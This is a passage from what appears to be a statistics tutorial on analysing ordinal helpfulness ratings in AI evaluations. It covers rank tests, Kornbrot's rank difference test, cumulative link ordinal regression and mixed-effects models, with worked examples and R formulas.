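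Using this test on paired data ignores which ratings came from the same person. In a before-and-after example from the McGill University slides, an unpaired t-test gives p = 0.43, while a t-test on the paired differences gives a p-value that rounds to 0.000. People differed far more from one another than they changed, and only the paired analysis removed the differences between people. The same can happen with rank tests.

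### Subtracting before ranking

The signed-rank test subtracts one score from the other within each pair, then ranks the differences by absolute size. The scores the analyst assigns to the ratings determine which differences are larger, and therefore how they rank.

Suppose 24 readers compare a new system with an old one. All 24 rate the new output "somewhat helpful". Twelve rate the old output "not helpful" and the other twelve rate it "helpful". The table shows the results of three tests on these ratings under four score mappings, all of which score "not helpful" as 0 and "helpful" as 1.

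| Score for "somewhat helpful" | Rank sums, new : old | Signed-rank p | Paired t-test p | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78 : 222 | 0.03 (old better) | 0.009 (old better) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 150 : 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 222 : 78 | 0.03 (new better) | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 222 : 78 | 0.03 (new better) | 0.009 (new better) | 1 |

With a middle score of 0.5, all 24 differences have the same size, so each has rank 12.5 and the rank sums are equal. With a middle score of 0.8, the new system wins by 0.8 in twelve pairs and loses by 0.2 in the other twelve. The small losses take ranks 1 to 12 and the large wins take ranks 13 to 24, which sum to 222. The expected sum under the null hypothesis is 150 and the variance is 1,153.5, so *z* = (222 − 150)/√1,153.5 = 2.12 and p = 0.03. A middle score of 0.2 makes the wins small and the losses large, and the result reverses.

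The row for 0.51 is the most worrying. The t-test result barely changes, because the average difference is only 0.01. The signed-rank result changes as much as it does at 0.8, because twelve differences of 0.51 all outrank twelve of 0.49. On a three-category scale, the signed-rank test can give only three results for any set of ratings, depending on whether the middle score is below, exactly or above one half. For the twelve readers who compared notes A and B, the exact p-values are 0.012, 0.031 and 0.070. People who choose the signed-rank test to avoid deciding how far apart the categories are still make that decision, and if they score the steps as equal, they assume the steps are exactly equal.

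The two systems in the 24-pair example differ, since one always gets a middling rating and the other never does. The null hypothesis that their labels are exchangeable is therefore false, so the p-value of 0.03 is not a false positive. But the ratings don't establish which system is better, and which one the test favours depends on the score given to the middle rating. With equally spaced scores, the test doesn't detect the difference.

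You can check a real data set for this problem by counting wins and losses within each kind of disagreement between two ratings. Three categories allow three kinds: "helpful" against "somewhat helpful", "somewhat helpful" against "not helpful", and "helpful" against "not helpful". If one system wins at least as many pairs as it loses within each kind, its rank sum cannot be the smaller one under any mapping. Note A passes this check, with wins and losses of 5 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 0. The new system in the 24-pair example fails because it loses one kind 12 to 0 and wins another 12 to 0.

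Computer rounding can also change the spacing between scores. Dividing 1-to-5 ratings by 5 should not affect the test, but computers store most decimals inexactly. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.8 − 0.6 comes out slightly above 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 slightly below it. A program that ranks these results without rounding them will treat two one-step differences as different sizes. Whole-number scores avoid the problem. Klamer's *Package 'rankdifferencetest'*, for the statistics language R, includes a setting that rounds the differences before ranking them.

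### The objection and the replies

In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) object to using the signed-rank test on ordinal ratings. Researchers in their field, human–computer interaction, often use it this way, and the test appears 61 times in the conference papers they reviewed. They argue that people confuse two assumptions. A non-parametric test doesn't need normally distributed data, but it may still need "metric" data, meaning data with known distances between values. Unlike the rank-sum and Friedman tests, the signed-rank test needs metric data because it subtracts one rating from another, and subtraction makes no sense for categories that have only an order.

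They concede that such an assumption is unlikely to cause trouble by itself if researchers state it openly. The 24-pair example suggests this conclusion may be too lenient for a single three-category question where readers disagree about the old system. It seems about right for data like the twelve readers', where one note is favoured at least as often as the other in every kind of disagreement.

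"Metric" also overstates what the test requires. Sidney Siegel, whose 1956 textbook made the test popular, said that it needs an "ordered metric" scale, on which the analyst can rank the distances between values without knowing how large they are. For helpfulness ratings, the analyst must know whether the step from "not helpful" to "somewhat helpful" is larger than, smaller than or equal to the next one. This is a weaker assumption than the interval scale that the t-test needs if the scores are to measure helpfulness. But five categories have ten pairwise distances to rank, and analysts rarely have evidence about any of them.

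Derrick and White simulated paired answers to a five-point question by cutting a continuous normal variable into five categories and scoring them in equal steps. They conclude that if people perceive the categories of a five-point question as equally spaced, an analyst may use methods such as the t-test. The same reasoning would justify subtracting ratings in the signed-rank test, provided there is evidence that readers see the steps as equal.

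An analyst could instead treat the scores as a policy about how much each rating is worth, as Community Notes may do. The steps between ratings are then equal by decision, so subtracting scores is legitimate. But such a policy concerns the average score, so a t-test fits better than the signed-rank test, which does not compare averages. In the example with 80 mild and 40 strong preferences, the two notes had equal averages but unequal rank sums.

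The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so it avoids the objection and gives p = 1 for the 24 pairs under every mapping. Another proposal uses more than the direction.

### Kornbrot's rank difference test

Kornbrot (1990) proposed the rank difference test as an alternative to the signed-rank test for ordinal data. It ranks the ratings before subtracting as well as after. In Klamer's description, the analyst pools all the ratings from both systems, ranks them together with average ranks for ties, and then runs an ordinary signed-rank test on the paired ranks. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't change the pooled ranks, so the result stays the same.

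Kornbrot's own example uses times rather than questionnaire answers. Thirteen people solved problems after taking a drug and after taking a placebo, and the measure of alertness was the time per problem. A researcher could equally report problems per minute, which contains the same information but can put differences in a different order. Going from 2 seconds to 3 is a smaller change than going from 10 seconds to 12, but in problems per minute it is the larger change, from 30 to 20 compared with 6 to 5. The signed-rank test therefore gives different results for times and rates. The rank difference test gives the same result for both. RDocumentation, a site that hosts guides to R packages, shows this result as *z* = 1.12 and p = 0.26.

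Pooling the 24 pairs in the example gives 48 ratings. The twelve "not helpful" ratings have an average rank of 6.5, the 24 "somewhat helpful" ratings 24.5 and the twelve "helpful" ratings 42.5. The difference in ranks is therefore +18 for twelve readers and −18 for the other twelve, so the rank sums are equal and p = 1 under every mapping.

Kornbrot recommended the rank difference test for all paired comparisons unless the data are both on an interval scale and of known distribution. In a doctoral dissertation, *Robustness And Power Of The Kornbrot Rank Difference, Signed Ranks*, Haidous (2012) examined that advice with simulated samples of 10, 15 and 20 pairs and found no substantial gain in power over the signed-rank test. This hardly weakens the main argument for the rank difference test, which is that its result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The simulations used five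 continuous distributions, such as the normal, so they are a poor guide to three-category ratings with many ties.

A more serious problem is that the rank difference test still assigns distances to the categories, based on how often people used each one. The distance between two neighbouring categories is the average of their rating counts, which for the 24 pairs is (12 + 24)/2 = 18 at both steps. Extra "not helpful" ratings widen the bottom step and extra "helpful" ratings widen the top one, though neither count measures how much more helpful one category is than the next.

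In the example with twelve readers, this can change whether the difference between the notes is significant. Three readers gave both notes the same rating. The example didn't specify which rating, because neither the t-test nor the signed-rank test uses it, but Kornbrot's test does. Its p-value is 0.012 if all three rated both notes "helpful", which makes the top step wider, and 0.070 if all three rated both notes "not helpful", which makes the bottom step wider.

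## Modelling the categories directly: ordinal regression

Kornbrot's test does not require the analyst to choose scores, but it still turns each category into a number and subtracts one number from another. Ordinal regression treats the answers as categories throughout, estimating how likely readers are to give each answer and how those probabilities differ between systems.

Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression over both t-tests and rank tests because it uses the order of the categories without needing a score for each one. Of the 594 analyses of ordinal data they counted in recent conference papers in their field, only ten used a cumulative link model, the standard kind of ordinal regression.

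### From impressions to categories

The cumulative link model assumes that each reader forms an impression of how helpful a note is, which can fall anywhere on a continuous line. Nobody observes this impression, so statisticians call it a latent variable. Two cut-off points on the line, called thresholds, separate the three answers. A reader answers "not helpful" if the impression falls below the lower threshold, "somewhat helpful" if it falls between the two, and "helpful" if it falls above the upper one. In general, *K* categories need *K* − 1 thresholds.

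The thresholds can have any spacing, so the model can represent readers who move easily from "not helpful" to "somewhat helpful" but reserve "helpful" for exceptional notes. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, simulated five patterns of thresholds for a five-point scale. A latent value of 2.5 became a rating of 3, 4 or 5, depending on the pattern.

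Thresholds can also make opinion look more divided than it is. Suppose readers' impressions follow a normal curve, and "somewhat helpful" covers only impressions within 0.3 standard deviations of the average. Then 38% of readers answer "not helpful", 24% "somewhat helpful" and 38% "helpful". The ratings are concentrated at the two ends, although impressions are most common in the middle.

To turn this account into a model, the analyst assumes a shape for the curve of impressions. *F*(*z*) is the proportion of that curve below the point *z*. If the new system is more helpful, its whole curve lies further up the line by an amount β, so fewer impressions fall below each threshold:

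P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *F*(τₖ − β*x*)

Here *Y* is the rating, τₖ is the threshold above category *k*, and *x* is 0 for the old system and 1 for the new one. The formula gives the probability of a rating in category *k* or lower, which is why the model has "cumulative" in its name. Subtraction gives the probability of a single category:

P(*Y* = *k*) = P(*Y* ≤ *k*) − P(*Y* ≤ *k* − 1)

The latent line has no natural zero or unit, so software sets the average impression of the old system to 0 and gives the curve a standard width. It then finds the thresholds and shift that make the observed ratings most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Christensen explains in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* that the likelihood of the basic model has only one peak, so the search cannot settle on a lower one.

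### A worked example

Suppose 25% of readers rate an old system's notes "not helpful", 35% "somewhat helpful" and 40% "helpful". The most common choice for *F* is the logistic curve, which looks much like a normal curve with slightly heavier tails. A proportion *p* of the area under this curve lies to the left of the logit of *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A quarter of the impressions lie below the lower threshold, so τ₁ = ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. "Not helpful" and "somewhat helpful" together make up 60%, so τ₂ = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.

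Now suppose the new system shifts impressions up by 0.9. The probability of "not helpful" becomes *F*(−1.10 − 0.9) = *F*(−2.00) = 0.12. The probability of "somewhat helpful" or lower becomes *F*(0.41 − 0.9) = *F*(−0.49) = 0.38. The probability of "somewhat helpful" is therefore 0.38 − 0.12 = 0.26, and the probability of "helpful" is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

| System | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Helpful |
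|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| New | 12% | 26% | 62% |

If the categories are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the mean rises from 0.575 to 0.75. This increase is close to the gap between the best existing notes and the Supernotes. The model's fit does not depend on these scores.

We can also use the two rows to compare a random rating of the new system with a random rating of the old one. The new system's rating is higher 44% of the time, equal 37% of the time and lower 19% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the new system wins about 62% of the time.

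More readers rate the new system at least "somewhat helpful" (88% against 75%), and more rate it "helpful" (62% against 40%). This lead at both cuts between categories is called stochastic dominance. A shift of the whole curve always produces it, so if a single shift describes the data, the new system has the higher mean under any scoring that keeps the categories in order.

### Odds ratios, logit and probit

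The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the example, the old system's odds of a "helpful" rating are 0.40/0.60.

| Event | Odds, old system | Odds, new system | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "helpful" | 0.667 | 1.640 | 2.46 |
| at least "somewhat helpful" | 3.00 | 7.38 | 2.46 |

The odds ratio is the same in both rows because the model uses a logistic curve. The logarithm of the odds of a rating above category *k* is β*x* − τₖ. Going from the old system to the new one adds β to this logarithm at every threshold, which multiplies the odds by *e*^β, here *e*^0.9 = 2.46. This is why the logit version is also called the proportional odds model.

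With an odds ratio of about 2.5, the probability that readers answer "helpful" rises from 40% to 62%, which makes that answer 1.55 times as likely, not two and a half times. Syiem and Velloso, who advocate the method, suggest reporting an odds ratio of 0.303 as people being "approximately 3.3 times" less likely to give a higher rating, which is true of the odds but not of the probability.

The probit version uses a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its thresholds for the old system are −0.67 and 0.25, and a shift of 0.55 gives the new system 11%, 27% and 62%, almost the same shares as before. The probit shift is smaller than the logistic shift of 0.9 mainly because the standard logistic curve is wider, with a standard deviation of 1.81. A probit shift is easier to compare with other effect sizes because it is measured in standard deviations. The choice between logit and probit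 rarely matters much. Taylor and colleagues also found that the models work fairly well when the true latent curve has a different shape from the assumed one.

When the only thing in the model is a comparison of two unpaired systems, ordinal regression closely resembles a test from the previous section. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* describes the rank-sum test as a special case of the proportional odds model. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, gives a formula for converting the odds ratio (OR) into the chance that a random rating from one group beats one from the other:

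OR^0.65/(1 + OR^0.65)

In his medical data, with seven categories, the formula gave 0.603 and a direct count gave 0.600. In the simulations in Harrell's *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (2022), the agreement remained nearly perfect even when the odds ratio differed between cuts. In the three-category example, the formula gives 64% instead of 62%. With so few categories, calculating the figure from the shares is safer.

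Unlike the rank-sum test, ordinal regression describes how the ratings are distributed and can include other variables, such as the length of a note or the reader's politics. Without random effects, the model treats every rating as independent, even when one rater gave many of them. The next section covers random effects, which account for this.

### Reporting probabilities instead of latent units

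A shift of 0.9 on the latent scale means little to most readers. Analysts can convert it into category probabilities, as in the table for the two systems, and give an interval for each probability.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports its results both as an odds ratio and as percentages. Raters used a five-point scale to judge how well labels fitted concepts. An automated pipeline had produced some of the labels, and people had written the rest. The odds ratio in favour of the pipeline was 2.38, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 1.23 to 4.01. The pipeline's labels received one of the top two ratings 79% of the time, and the human labels 63% of the time. The percentages are much easier to understand, and they show how good the labels were as well as which were better.

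Converting to probabilities also prevents the common mistake of assuming that the most likely rating is the one whose range contains the average latent value. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study in which people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality and rated the usefulness of the training from 1 to 5. In one group, the average latent value was −0.49, between the thresholds for a rating of 4 (−1.14 and −0.25), and they concluded that 4 was the most likely rating. But their model gives 4 a probability of 34% and 5 a probability of 40%, because the top category includes everything above its threshold. In the actual data, 12 of the 26 people in the group chose 4 and nine chose 5, so their conclusion matches the data even though it doesn't follow from the model. Similarly, in the example with old and new systems, the old system's average impression of 0 lies in the "somewhat helpful"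 range, but its most common rating is "helpful".

An analyst who needs a mean can still calculate one by multiplying each category's predicted probability by its score and adding the results, as *Predicted means for a PO model* shows. A platform can apply its own scoring policy at this stage, and a critic can apply a different one without refitting the model.

### One shift for every threshold

The model has a single β for all thresholds. In the logit version, this means the odds ratio must be the same at every threshold, which is called the proportional odds assumption. This assumption fails if, for example, a new system turns many "somewhat helpful" ratings into "helpful" ones but produces just as many useless notes as before.

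The usual check compares the basic model with one that estimates a separate odds ratio for each cut. Christensen illustrates it with 72 ratings of wine by nine judges, who scored bitterness in five categories. Leaving the grape skins in contact with the juice made the wine more bitter, with a common odds ratio of 4.61. The separate estimates for the four cuts were 5.03, 4.53, 5.34 and 2.86. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the fit of the two models gave p = 0.90, so there was no sign that the true odds ratios differed. But the test had little chance of finding a modest difference. Only seven of the 72 ratings were in the top category, and the estimate of 2.86 depends on them.

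Comparing separate odds ratios by eye is even less reliable. Harrell simulated ten trials of 210 people in which the true odds ratio was 0.3 at every cut. At the highest cut, the estimates ranged from 0.16 to 1.00. He recommends instead checking how much the predicted probabilities change when the assumption is relaxed, with intervals for those changes. In his medical data, allowing the treatment a separate effect at each cut changed the predictions by only two percentage points on average.

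He also gives a three-category example in which the assumption is false. In terms of helpfulness, the true shares and the ones a proportional odds model would estimate from a very large sample are:

| System | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, true | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Old, model | 42.1% | 15.8% | 42.1% |
| New, true | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| New, model | 27.3% | 14.2% | 58.5% |

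The true odds ratio is 1.56 for "at least somewhat helpful" and 2.25 for "helpful". The model's estimate of 1.93 is a compromise between them, and its predicted shares are all within about four percentage points of the true ones. Harrell quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who argued that anyone willing to split a three-point scale at either cut has little reason to object to such a compromise.

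Splitting the scale also discards information. In Harrell's seven-category data, the best possible split was equivalent to discarding 44% of the sample. The loss is smaller with three categories. Suppose 25% of ratings are "not helpful", 35% are in the middle category and 40% are "helpful", and the difference being tested is small and satisfies proportional odds. Separating "helpful" from the rest is then equivalent to discarding about 18% of the sample, and separating "not helpful" from the rest to discarding about 36%.

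Senn's argument works when both cuts favour the same system. It is less convincing for the 24 readers who all rated a new system "somewhat helpful" while half rated the old one "helpful" and half "not helpful". The new system is far better at the lower cut and far worse at the upper one, so a model with a single shift estimates that shift as exactly zero and hides a large difference.

A partial proportional odds model estimates a separate effect of the system at each cut. Harrell prefers a Bayesian version with a prior that favours similar effects but has less influence as the sample grows. He compared the approaches on samples of 100 people per group drawn from the true shares in the table. At the lower cut, the typical error in the log odds ratio was 0.358 with one common effect, 0.308 with separate effects and 0.303 with the best Bayesian version. Letting the effects differ therefore reduced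 the error, but adding the prior made little further difference.

### Equal spread and shared thresholds

The basic model also assumes that impressions of the two systems vary equally. A system that writes brilliant notes for some posts and useless ones for others would break this assumption. The remedy is to give the new system its own spread, σ, relative to the old one:

P(*Y* ≤ *k*) = *F*((τₖ − β*x*)/σ)

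For the true shares in the last table, this model estimates that impressions of the new system vary 1.8 times as much as those of the old one. The estimated shift, which measures how much better the new system is, rises from 0.66 to 1.15 even though the ratings are the same.

These ratings cannot show whether the spread really differs. Three categories and two systems give only four free proportions, since the third share in each row follows from the other two. A model with two thresholds, a shift and a spread has four parameters, so it can reproduce any such table exactly. A model with two thresholds and a separate odds ratio at each cut can do the same. Under the first model, the pattern comes from more variable notes, and under the second, from different effects at the two cuts. Five categories would give eight free proportions, enough to test the unequal-spread model.

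The model also assumes that all readers use the same thresholds, but one reader may rate a response "helpful" that another would rate "somewhat helpful". A random intercept shifts all of a reader's thresholds up or down by the same amount, so it cannot represent a reader who avoids both extremes, whose lower threshold is unusually low and upper threshold unusually high.

Analysts can estimate separate thresholds for each group of people, but this takes a lot of data. *Ordinal Models*, a workshop for psychologists, uses mood ratings from 1,160 festivalgoers at six events. A model that shifted all the thresholds together for each event estimated that people who had recently taken hallucinogens were in a better mood by 0.33 standard deviations (interval −0.09 to 0.84). A model with five separate thresholds for each event, 30 in all, estimated a difference of 0.09 (interval −1.69 to 1.64), which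 is too imprecise to show much about how hallucinogens relate to mood.

No model can correct for readers applying stricter thresholds to one system than to the other. If they distrust notes they know are AI-written and demand more before calling them "helpful", the ratings look the same as if the notes were worse. De and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the notes unlabelled.

### Sequential and adjacent-category models

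Sequential and adjacent-category models are two other kinds of ordinal regression. A sequential model treats the answer as a series of steps, in which a reader first decides whether a note is helpful at all and, if so, whether it is fully helpful. An adjacent-category model describes the choice between neighbouring categories, such as "somewhat helpful" and "helpful". Both allow the system to have a different effect for each step or pair of categories, but in a cumulative model, separate effects can make the thresholds cross and produce negative probabilities. The cumulative model is still the natural starting point for an ordinary helpfulness question, because readers probably form one overall impression.

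### Objections and replies

Software has made ordinal regression easier to fit, and reporting category probabilities removes much of the difficulty of explaining it. Both difficulties are common complaints about the method. Christensen's *ordinal* (2026), an R package, fits cumulative link models with or without random effects and includes tests for proportional odds and equal spread. Python users have fewer options. The statsmodels library fits the basic model, but *CAFE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calls R to fit ordinal models with random effects because Python has no standard program for them.

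Rare categories cause problems that are harder to fix. If nobody rates the new system "not helpful", its observed odds of being rated at least "somewhat helpful" are infinite, and a separate odds ratio at that cut has no finite estimate. The basic model can usually still estimate a common odds ratio from the other cut. Complicated models may fail to converge, meaning the search for the best-fitting values does not reach a stable answer. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, the researchers planned to fall back on a simpler model whenever the full one failed.

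Bayesian fitting is another way to keep estimates finite. The analyst adds a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. A prior cannot make up for missing data, however. Of the 184 festivalgoers who had recently taken hallucinogens, none chose either of the two lowest moods. With a prior, the workshop's adjacent-category model could still estimate the drug's effect on the choice between those two moods, but the interval ran from −2.00 to 3.02, nearly the same range as the prior alone would have given.

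The model also doesn't suit every kind of rating. Syiem and Velloso warn that it can work poorly for a slider from 0 to 100, which has too many categories. It doesn't suit averages of several items either. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how labels naming a comment's source affect judgements of its reasoning, fitted ordinal models to single ratings but not to trust scores that combined several items.

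The latent variable may not exist, because readers may not judge helpfulness on a single scale. One reader may reject a note because it is false and another because it is irrelevant, and these faults need not be amounts of the same thing. An analyst can still use the model by reading it only as a claim about the ratings, that switching systems multiplies the odds of a higher rating by the same factor at every cut. That claim can be true however readers decide on their ratings.

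Anyone who wants to know how far apart the categories are does need the latent line. The thresholds of −1.10 and 0.41 depend on the choice of a logistic curve and, like the distances in Kornbrot's test, on how often people used each category. Ordinal regression therefore replaces the assumption of equal steps with an assumption about the shape of an unobserved curve. The analyst can partly check this assumption, because a single shift of the curve has to fit the ratings at every cut.

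Finally, some analysts doubt that the extra work changes any conclusions. In *Label Over Logic?*, refitting the linear models of single ratings as ordinal ones did not change the conclusions. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, also refitted three models. It argues that linear and ordinal models should agree when ratings are not very skewed and do not cluster at either end of the scale. Its quality ratings met that description better than its ratings of understanding, up to 37% of which were in the top category.

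The workshop replies that an analyst can't know whether the results agree without fitting an ordinal model. It includes a deliberately chosen pair of films for which a t-test and an ordinal model give different answers about which one viewers liked more. Such cases show that the choice of method can matter, but they aren't evidence that it often does.

Syiem and Velloso's evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the virtual-reality study, the original researchers compared four ways of learning on nine measures of workload and found no significant differences. The ordinal models showed two, for physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). But the models compared three groups with a fourth on each measure, which makes 27 comparisons, and about one of those would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance alone. For physical demand, a rank test of the same two groups found no significant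 difference.

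## Allowing for differences between raters and items: mixed-effects models

Basic ordinal regression, like the t-test and the rank tests, treats every rating or pair of ratings as independent. But 1,008 ratings from 42 people contain less information than one rating each from 1,008 people. Many psychologists and linguists would deal with this problem before worrying about how far apart the categories are, because it arises with any kind of measurement.

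*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with an invented test of two cat foods. For 28 days, an expert gives a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, which makes 56 meals. If only seven cats take part, one for each day of the week, the 56 meals are much weaker evidence about cats in general than they first seem, because some cats eat more than others at every meal and some have a favourite recipe.

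Raters likewise differ in how generous they are and in which system they prefer, and items differ too. Experimental psychologists had long allowed for differences between participants when Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that language researchers should also allow for differences between words. If people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the gap may come from those particular words rather than from a general difference between nouns and verbs. In an AI evaluation, prompts and posts correspond to the words.

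Clark proposed a test statistic that accounted for variation among both participants and words. Many researchers settled for two separate tests instead, one on each participant's averages and one on each word's averages. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that either test alone could, in extreme cases, give at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Requiring both to be significant helps, but each test still leaves out one source of variation.

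A mixed-effects model accounts for variation between raters and between items at the same time. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) presented it as a comprehensive solution for that field. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) suggested using such models when people rate the output of language systems.

### The linear mixed model

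A mixed model combines fixed and random effects. The difference between two systems is a fixed effect, because a repeat of the study would compare the same two systems. Raters and posts have random effects, because a repeat would use different ones. The model estimates how much raters and posts vary, which indicates how much the result might change with new raters and posts.

For the score that rater *r* gives system *s* on item *i*, the model is

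*Y*ᵣᵢₛ = β₀ + β₁*x*ₛ + *u*ᵣ + *w*ᵢ + *a*ᵣ*x*ₛ + *b*ᵢ*x*ₛ + *e*ᵣᵢₛ

where *x*ₛ is −½ for the old system and ½ for the new one.

| Term | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | average score over both systems | fixed |
| β₁ | average difference between the systems | fixed |
| *u*ᵣ | the rater's general tendency towards high or low ratings | random intercept |
| *w*ᵢ | the item's general tendency towards high or low ratings | random intercept |
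| *a*ᵣ | how far the rater's own difference between systems departs from β₁ | random slope |
| *b*ᵢ | how far the item's own difference between systems departs from β₁ | random slope |
| *e*ᵣᵢₛ | whatever the other terms leave unexplained | residual |

The model assumes that each kind of random effect follows a normal distribution centred on zero and that the residuals are independent of one another.

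Suppose β₀ is 0.67 and β₁ is 0.17, close to the Supernotes results. Ann is a generous rater (*u* = 0.10) who favours Supernotes slightly less than most people (*a* = −0.05). Post 17 gets low ratings (*w* = −0.20), but the Supernote has an unusually large lead there (*b* = 0.15). Ann's expected difference between the two notes is 0.17 − 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.27. Her expected average rating for the two is 0.67 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.57, so the model predicts 0.435 for the existing note and 0.705 for the Supernote. If she answers "somewhat helpful" and "helpful", the residuals are 0.065 and 0.295.

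### Formulas with and without slopes

The R package lme4 is widely used to fit these models. De and colleagues describe a model with intercepts only, which in lme4 is

```
score ~ system + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)
```

The part before the first bracket contains the fixed effects, and the 1 stands for an intercept. This version lets people and posts have different baselines but assumes that the gap between systems is the same for every person and every post. Adding slopes removes that assumption:

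```
score ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item)
```

The second formula also estimates the correlation between intercepts and slopes. With a three-category rating, that correlation can arise from the scale itself. A rater who calls nearly everything "helpful" has little room to rate the better system higher, so generous raters tend to show smaller differences.

The model can also include an intercept for each combination of rater and item, `(1 | rater:item)`. For example, Ann may dislike any note on a post about her favourite politician, which would lower both of her ratings for that post. The analyst can separate this effect from the residual only if each rater rates the same item more than once, as in a paired design.

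### Crossed and nested designs

The right formula depends on who rated what. In a crossed design, raters share items. In the diagrams below, AB means that the rater rated both systems' outputs for the post.

| Crossed | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | AB | AB | | AB |
| Ben | AB | | AB | AB |
| Cara | | AB | AB | AB |

If each rater has items that nobody else rates, the items are nested within raters.

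| Nested | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 | Post 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | AB | AB | | | | |
| Ben | | | AB | AB | | |
| Cara | | | | | AB | AB |

Papers often use "nested" for both nested and crossed designs. De and colleagues write that their mixed model of the forced choices captured "the nested structure in the data". The choices were nested within participants, but about five people judged each post, so participants and posts were crossed. Their model had separate intercepts for participants and posts, which suits a crossed design, and the wording did not affect the results.

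It could mislead someone who copies the analysis, because lme4 has a special notation for nesting. `(1 | rater/item)` means `(1 | rater) + (1 | rater:item)`, which has no term for what the ratings of a post have in common across raters. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) reports this mistake in published work, notably in diary studies that treat days as nested within people although everyone answered on the same days. The mistake ignores variation between items and can produce many false positives.

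Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, use the nested notation correctly. They tested whether language models rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly in a simulated news feed. Each of 100 statements had its own ten simulation runs, and run 3 for one statement was unrelated to run 3 for another, so runs are nested within statements. But their formula has no random slope for repetition, which would let its effect vary between statements. Its standard errors therefore shrink with the number of ratings, about 336,000, even though there are only 100 statements from which to estimate that variation.

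Some studies match neither diagram exactly. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), a language model drafted statements that a small group might agree on, using opinions the members had written. The members then rated the drafts, so raters and statements were crossed within a group, but different groups rated different statements. Each person rated each of their group's statements twice, which helps to separate a lasting opinion of a statement from momentary inconsistency.

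The random part of the formula for four common designs is:

- Raters share items and rate both systems on each: `(1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item)`. Leaving out the slopes makes the standard error too small.
- Each rater has separate items and rates both systems on each: `(1 + system | rater) + (1 | rater:item)`. If the data file numbers every rater's posts from 1, a term for `item` alone will treat Ann's post 1 and Ben's post 1 as the same post.
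- Raters share items, but each rater sees only one system: `(1 | rater) + (1 + system | item)`. No one has rated both systems, so the data cannot show a rater slope. Leaving out the rater intercept would let a few generous people make one system look better.
- Raters see both systems, but on different items: `(1 + system | rater) + (1 | item)`. Here the data cannot show an item slope. Leaving out the item intercept would let a few easy posts favour one system.

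### Intercepts cancel in a paired design

In a paired design, the intercepts do little to make the comparison of systems more trustworthy. Subtracting the old system's score from the new one's, for the same rater and item, gives

*D*ᵣᵢ = β₁ + *a*ᵣ + *b*ᵢ + *d*ᵣᵢ

where *d*ᵣᵢ is the difference between the two residuals. The intercepts were the same in both scores, so they have gone. For Ann and post 17, the expected difference of 0.27 does not depend on her generosity or on the post's low ratings.

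The average of all the differences contains β₁ plus the average of the rater slopes, the average of the item slopes and the average of the residual differences. The variance of an average of independent values is their variance divided by how many there are. With *R* raters, *I* items and *N* rater–item pairs, spread evenly,

variance of the mean difference = σ²(rater slope)/*R* + σ²(item slope)/*I* + σ²(residual)/*N*

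Here "residual" refers to *d*ᵣᵢ, which has twice the variance of a single rating's residual. Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula for fully crossed designs, but their slopes are half as large because they code the two conditions as 1 and −1.

The Supernotes experiment had 42 raters, 100 posts and 504 pairs. De and colleagues fitted no slopes, so their results do not show how much the difference between notes varied from person to person or from post to post. The standard deviations in this calculation are invented: 0.15 for rater slopes, 0.25 for post slopes and 0.45 for the residual. They give

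0.15²/42 + 0.25²/100 + 0.45²/504 = 0.000536 + 0.000625 + 0.000402 = 0.001563

The standard error is the square root, 0.040.

A paired t-test on all 504 differences does not separate the sources of variation. Each difference has a variance of 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.2875 and a standard deviation of 0.536, so the test's standard error is 0.536/√504 = 0.024. The next table compares several analyses of the same imaginary data.

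| Analysis | Slopes it allows for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| mixed model with rater and post intercepts | none | 0.022 |
| paired t-test on 504 differences | none | 0.024 |
| t-test on 42 rater averages | raters | 0.033 |
| t-test on 100 post averages | posts | 0.033 |
| mixed model with both kinds of slope | raters and posts | 0.040 |

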